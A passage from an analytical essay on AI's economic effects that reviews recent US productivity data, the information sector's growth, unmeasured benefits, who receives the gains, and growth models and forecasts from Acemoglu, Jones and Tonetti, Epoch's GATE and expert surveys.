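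They nevertheless see grounds for "cautious optimism" in the 1990s. From about mid-1996, labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP in the same way, and a sustained boom in both followed. When they ran the model using only data up to 1997, the results were similarly mixed. The parallel shows that a boom is still possible after weak TFP figures at this stage, but not that one is likely, because the two economists chose a period that they already knew had ended in a boom. It would be more useful to know how often the model has given such readings without a boom following.

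### How much one industry can add

The clearest sign of faster growth is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The sector's output per worker has typically grown faster than that of the rest of the economy, but its growth has averaged only 7.7% a year since 2010.

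An industry's effect on the total depends on its share of value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it buys from others. The information sector has 1.8% of American workers, but the data behind the blog's graph imply that each produces about four times the national average, which gives the sector about 7% of output at 2017 prices. The share is probably smaller at current prices because software and telecommunications have become cheaper relative to other things, so the table also shows the result for a 5% share.

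| Sector's share of value added | Contribution to the economy's 2.2% growth | Part due to growth above the sector's own average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 7% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |

Output per worker across the whole economy grew about one percentage point faster than its average since 2010. The information sector's unusually fast growth could explain between a third and just under half of that difference. This is a large effect for a sector with so few workers, but more than half of the improvement remains to be explained.

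It is also unclear whether AI helped workers in the sector get more done. A data centre may cost billions of dollars and employ a few hundred people, so renting out its computers adds much output but few workers. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms adopting AI rent it from providers instead of buying their own equipment. When an accounting firm pays for a chatbot, the provider's sales count as output of the information sector, whether or not the accountants become more productive. The 13.7% therefore probably reflects the building boom as well as the use of AI.

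### Whether AI's gains are already visible

In the Financial Times in February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, suggested that companies were beginning to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. He pointed out that the government had revised its count of new jobs in 2025 down by about 403,000 while output had remained strong, so output per worker was higher than previously thought. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

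Aleximas reports that Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, came to agree that the data reflected gains from AI. Furman calculated that productivity had grown 2.8% over the latest year and was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic.

Some of this evidence has since weakened. Brynjolfsson cited an estimate, made before the official data, of 3.7% growth in the last quarter of 2025. A chart in Brown's (2026) *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* now shows 0.2%. A government shutdown caused some of the shortfall, and the productivity figures exclude government, so the revision weakens the evidence less than it first appears to. But yearly productivity growth has also slipped from Furman's figure of 2.8% to 2.4%, while AI use has increased.

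The timing is a bigger difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Furman's comparison with the 2020 forecast has the same problem, since almost half of the period had passed before ChatGPT appeared. Other possible causes of the improvement include the wave of new businesses after the pandemic and the large number of people who moved to better jobs. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

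If AI were responsible, growth should have picked up most in the industries best suited to using it. Soto and colleagues divide industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but that group was already growing faster, and growth in all three has followed fairly consistent trends over time. This is evidence against a large effect from AI, although data this noisy could easily hide a small one.

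A rough calculation from the surveys gives an effect in between. If 41% of people use AI for work and save 3% of their time, as Danish users reported, the saving is 1.2% of all working time. If people turned all of that time into output, it would add 0.4 points a year to productivity growth over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. That is half of the 0.8-point difference between recent growth and the pre-pandemic rate. The executives' estimate of 0.1 points a year would explain only an eighth. AI has probably contributed something by now, but the national figures would look much the same if it had contributed very little.

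Even a large effect could be hard to see in the statistics. Statisticians often estimate a service industry's output from its revenue, adjusted with a price index. If AI lets a law firm do the same work in half the time and competition halves its fees, the firm's revenue falls. If the price index misses part of the fall in fees, the firm appears to have produced less.

### Benefits and costs outside GDP

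Many people use AI without paying for it, and GDP includes only what they pay. A person who once paid a translator $50 and now uses a free chatbot is better off, yet GDP is $50 lower unless they spend the money on something else. Some of the value enters GDP through advertising, but not in proportion to what the user gains.

One way to estimate the missing value is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in 2025 and found an average of $98 for one month. With about 82 million American adults using it, the total for 2024 came to roughly $97 billion, or about a third of one percent of American GDP. That is many times what consumers paid AI companies. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the figure may overstate what users would spend. The estimate is also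 for 2024, when models were much weaker and had far fewer users.

More choice can benefit consumers even when average quality falls. Aleximas summarises a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025 as people began writing with language models. The average book got worse, but the thousand most successful releases each month in each category were better than before. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the value readers get from new books, beyond what they pay, could eventually rise by 25 to 50%.

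Health gains are another benefit that output figures record badly. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers instead of 262. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which doctors may have missed, fell from 93 to 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The saved readings lower the cost of screening, but GDP has no entry for a woman who avoids an advanced cancer, and her cheaper treatment would actually reduce health spending. (The same is true of a crash that a self-driving taxi avoids, since GDP includes the car repairs.)

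GDP also overstates what the country gains from the data centres themselves, because it includes the computing services they provide without subtracting the value their chips lose each year. If American data centres hold $500 billion of chips that last five years, that loss is about $100 billion a year. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to increase overall inflation, so people who never use AI pay some of the costs.

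### Who receives the gains

American workers have received little of the recent growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, but hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. Baker calculates that total wages rose by 0.6% after inflation.

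AI is not the only possible reason. The labour share had been declining for two decades before ChatGPT, and the fighting with Iran has raised energy prices, which has held down real pay. The pattern still fits an economy in which growth comes from adding equipment, because the first income from a data centre goes to its owners and to the makers of its chips, many of them in Asia.

The gains may also be uneven among workers. In most experiments, less skilled people improve the most when given an AI tool. But outside experiments people choose whether to use AI, and aleximas cites data showing that use is concentrated among better-paid office workers and that managers use it at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. AI can therefore widen the gap between users and everyone else even if it narrows gaps among users. Soto and colleagues say early evidence points to slower hiring of young workers,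 which would deprive them of experience as well as pay.

Differences in AI use are larger between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened since the first half of the year. Subscriptions priced for Americans, weak internet connections and models that work less well in local languages limit use.

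Access to AI doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, researchers gave some an assistant based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did 8 to 10% worse.

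## Forecasts of economic growth from AI

The American figures are consistent with a modest effect from AI or with almost none, so economists also calculate how AI's effects on individual tasks would change a whole economy. Their estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over a decade to incomes that become infinite around 2060.

### Hulten's theorem and the low estimate

Many of these calculations use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of an efficient economy rises by that gain multiplied by the activity's share of all costs. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For a given fall in cost, TFP rises by the same amount whether AI replaces the bookkeepers or helps them.

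For AI, *AI Economics* (2026) splits the calculation into four factors:

TFP gain ≈ tasks AI can do × share of them worth doing with AI × labour's share of costs × gain per task

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Based on earlier research, he estimated that AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Only 23% of those would be worth automating, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre workers and writers suggested that AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, the overall saving was 14.4%, according to Acemoglu's article *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

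Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reports that an earlier version of the paper gave an estimate of 0.71%. The estimate fell below 0.55% once Acemoglu allowed for tasks that are harder than those in the experiments because success depends on context and has no objective measure. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP forecast as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, which is higher because AI also leads companies to invest more.

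The 23% is probably the weakest of the four numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a custom system, whereas an employee can ask a chatbot a question for a few cents. Acemoglu also held AI's abilities fixed, so his figure describes the effect of models from about 2023 once firms adopt them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that his paper makes claims about all of AI's economic effects after excluding the most important ones.

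Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid Acemoglu's calculation with different evidence and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 7% over a decade. This is ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates range from 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Aghion and Bunel expect the faster growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

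### How Merali gets to 20%

Merali, whose experiments gave office workers stronger and weaker models, put the results into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of about 20% over ten years. (The earlier experiment with translators had produced an estimate of at least 6.9%.)

| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of them worth doing with AI | 23% | 100% |
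| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain per task | 27% | 175% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% |

The 8% yearly fall in task time does not produce this result by itself. After ten years, a task would take 43% of its original time, so a worker would be 130% more productive. Multiplying 130% by 19.9% and 57% gives 14.8%. Merali starts instead from the 81.3% gain in earnings per minute that came with access to any model, then adds five years of progress at 8%, taking the middle of the decade as its average:

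1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.75

Merali also drops the 23%, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. The resulting total is about 28 times Acemoglu's. Dropping the 23% multiplies the result by 4.3, and the higher starting gain multiplies it by 3.0. Five years of improvement in AI, which the experiments set out to measure, has the smallest effect, multiplying it by 2.2.

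| Version of the calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's own | 19.9% |
| Ten years of progress, no starting gain | 14.8% |
| Starting gain of 7%, from the difference in average task time | 7.0% |
| Merali's own, with the 23% restored | 4.6% |
| Starting gain plus all ten years of progress | 36% |

The starting gain is doubtful because a few very fast workers pulled up average earnings per minute, while the average task took only slightly less time with AI. It also seems necessary to count only the tasks worth automating. Cheap models remove one reason for a firm not to use AI, but someone still has to check the answers and connect the model to the firm's other systems. On the other hand, if the 8% continued, productivity at the end of the decade would be higher than the midpoint suggests.

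Merali's growth estimate is one of the few that separate out the role of compute. If models improved only through better algorithms, at about 3.4% a year, the estimated gain over the decade would be 13% instead of 20%. The difference of about 7 percentage points would come from growth in compute, though the experiment measured compute's contribution very imprecisely.

Hulten's theorem is also exact only for small changes. A worker who becomes 175% more productive saves 64% of the time on a task. The affected labour makes up 11.3% of all costs (19.9% of 57%), so total costs fall by 7.2%. If people kept buying everything in the same proportions, output would rise by 7.8%. For output to rise by 19.9%, they would have to shift their spending heavily towards whatever AI had made cheap. The size of the gain depends on how easily one task can replace another, which is the subject of the next group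 of models.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. They combine the output of all tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below one when every task is essential. The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of single tasks, and the α terms are weights. Each task's share of the sum on the right equals its share of GDP. If AI makes the output of one task unlimited, its term falls to zero. For a task worth a share s of GDP, 1 − s of the sum remains, and GDP grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below one, the factor is

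(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2%, and unlimited output of half of all tasks would double it.

| Share of GDP with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
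| One third (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Performing all of that work without limit would then raise GDP by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from a later essay by Jones, but there it is the gain from making half of all inputs unlimited, which is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

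The formula behind these figures holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it omits what people could produce in those tasks once AI releases them from cognitive work. Suppose AI takes over half the economy's tasks, and everyone who did them moves to the other half and works as well as the people already there. The output of that other half doubles, and at σ = 0.5 GDP quadruples instead of doubling as the formula predicts. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the formula may be a fair guide to the first few years, but its estimates are too low for the long run.

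The main evidence that σ is low comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share that went to computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%.

### What past automation suggests

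Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past growth came from automation. When a machine first becomes as cheap as a worker at some task, switching to it saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

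To measure automation, the two economists asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share done by machines in each decade. Its answers imply that this share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points. The historical result therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and the economists warn that their numbers may change.

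The same model can simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two sets of historical numbers:

- **Automation continues as in the past.** Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.
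- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is a sign that the model is outside its realistic range, but it does show that growth keeps speeding up. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives revised figures in which growth reaches 13% in the fast case. Even so, the acceleration takes decades, because the tasks people still do limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

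The fast simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year. American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, so the economy has not followed that path so far. AI could still move it onto a similar one.

### Objections to slow growth

The elasticity is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Most of these studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that other estimates range from below one to above one, and they choose 0.5. Jones co-wrote both papers.

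The choice could decide whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the loop from ideas to automation and back. Below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and above one it keeps accelerating. They get 0.95 when automation continues as in the past, just under the threshold. Their rough formula for this number is

(0.5% + 1.7%/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is the yearly improvement in human work, 1.7% is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the initial growth of GDP. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaving the rest alone gives 1.3. A full recalculation would change the other numbers too, but the steady long-run path clearly has little margin.

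The speed of automation is just as uncertain. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human work each year, that work halves in about 41 years. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, skills now transfer between tasks, so automation no longer has to advance one task at a time, and historical data that end between 2017 and 2023 cannot show the change. Self-driving cars have spread slowly, which is a reason for caution. A robot that learned many jobs would spread faster, but nobody has yet shown one that does them all reliably.

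Some weak links may disappear without anyone automating them. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always done and must go on doing. But in a steam-powered factory, someone had to maintain the overhead shafts and belts, and electric motors made that job unnecessary. Bayesian Investor similarly expects that growth won't depend on most of the tasks AI cannot do, such as professional sport. This argument is stronger for tasks that exist because of how a company is organised than for those that people want for their own sake, such as the care of a confused elderly patient.

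*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that new ideas in the model improve all tasks alike, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate role for AI that improves AI. The essay suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow growth of human labour is what mainly limits economic growth, and digital workers would directly ease that limit.

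### GATE and the growth of digital labour

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of this kind built by Epoch AI. The first part represents how compute and algorithms produce more capable AI, and the second links capability to the share of tasks that AI automates. The third is a growth model in which investment responds to expected returns and expanding quickly costs extra.

Investment pays for chips and research. More training compute and better algorithms let AI perform a larger share of tasks, and more inference compute lets it do more of that work. Output rises, which leaves more to invest, and the cycle repeats. In Acemoglu's calculation, by contrast, spending more on chips does not change the share of tasks that AI can do.

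The main reason to expect fast growth is that people can build AI workers much faster than the human workforce grows, which in the United States is by about 0.3% a year. Suppose AI can do every task, and a computer that does one person's work costs $100,000, produces $100,000 of output a year and lasts five years. An economy with 100 of these computers that reinvests 40% of its output buys 40 a year. It needs 20 of those to replace computers that wear out, so it grows by 20%. If the price of a computer halves, the economy buys 80 and grows by 60%. An economy with a fixed number of workers could not sustain that rate by adding machines, because there would be fewer people to work with each one.

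The example assumes full automation. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so *GATE* users must supply their own guess. They can explore many combinations of assumptions, so a rapid takeoff in one run results from the inputs and is not evidence that they are right. Extra costs for rapid expansion can represent slow construction of data centres and power stations, but they poorly represent steps that chips cannot speed up, such as following patients for 52 weeks in a drug trial.

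### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked several groups for their own forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the results, counts 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

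| Scenario | Research | Software | Physical work | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews literature like a good PhD student | Does half of one-day freelance jobs | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Runs largely autonomous laboratories | Does almost all five-day freelance jobs | Drives taxis anywhere people can drive | 47% |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Works in any home or factory | 14% |

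The median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year in every group. Official and private forecasts are usually about 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so respondents expected AI to raise growth somewhat. Even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. That would make the economy 25% larger by then than growth of 2.5% would. The economists' 80% range for this scenario was 1% to 7%, which runs from weak growth to faster growth than the United States has had over any recent decade.

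The rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, resembles Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, where growth approaches 10% by 2040. Many economists expected growth to stay far below that because of slow adoption, an ageing population, political conflict and shortages of energy and chips. Some also noted that large numbers of people might stop working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth.

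### The scenarios compared with AI in December 2026

In mathematics, AI is well past the slow scenario and arguably at the rapid one. The survey closed before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Progress is less dramatic in fields that need physical experiments, where scientists report growing backlogs of untested ideas.

Software seems to be near the slow scenario's level or somewhat above it. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of complete freelance projects, though few of these were programming jobs. Driving falls short of the moderate scenario because Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped. The survey also counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, which rules out some impressive demonstrations.

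With four years left, a 39% probability for the slow scenario looks too high. But lowering it would not change the economists' growth forecast much. If the probability of the rapid scenario rose from 14% to 50%, and their forecasts for each scenario stayed the same, expected growth would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

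### Which assumptions separate the forecasts

Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from Anthropic's economic research institute, show how far the inputs alone can move a forecast. They use one model with three sets of assumptions about 2030 and attach no probabilities to them:

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
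| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each of the first three rows differs by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 between the modest and extreme cases, and together these differences make the TFP gain about 19 times as large in the extreme case. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies respond by adding equipment. In the extreme case, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

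The share of work that people do with AI is the easiest of these assumptions to check over time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. The modest scenario requires this share to reach 4% by the start of 2030, which means growth of about 35% a year. The substantial scenario requires 12% (about 85% a year), and the extreme one 30% (about 140% a year). Surveys of hours and tasks could distinguish these paths within two years, well before GDP data could. The number of AI users has grown faster than these rates, but a person can be a user while doing far less than 30% of their work with AI.

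Over longer periods, the assumptions about what limits growth matter more. In the scenario model, research raises output but does not automate anything further, so the model cannot produce the explosive growth that Jones and Tonetti find. *GATE* lets investment in compute speed up automation. If a few essential tasks always need people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. Their slow simulations with and without such tasks look the same for about 75 years, so data from the near future cannot show whether these tasks will eventually limit growth.

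Faster growth does not guarantee higher pay. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is a third higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, while income from capital is 81% higher. Pay is 11.5% lower in management, professional, sales and office work and 34% higher in other jobs, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Labour income lags partly because automation raises demand for equipment faster than companies can supply it, so more of the gains go to the owners of equipment. In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises by about 2%, but it would rise by about 5.5% if the supply of equipment fully kept up with demand.
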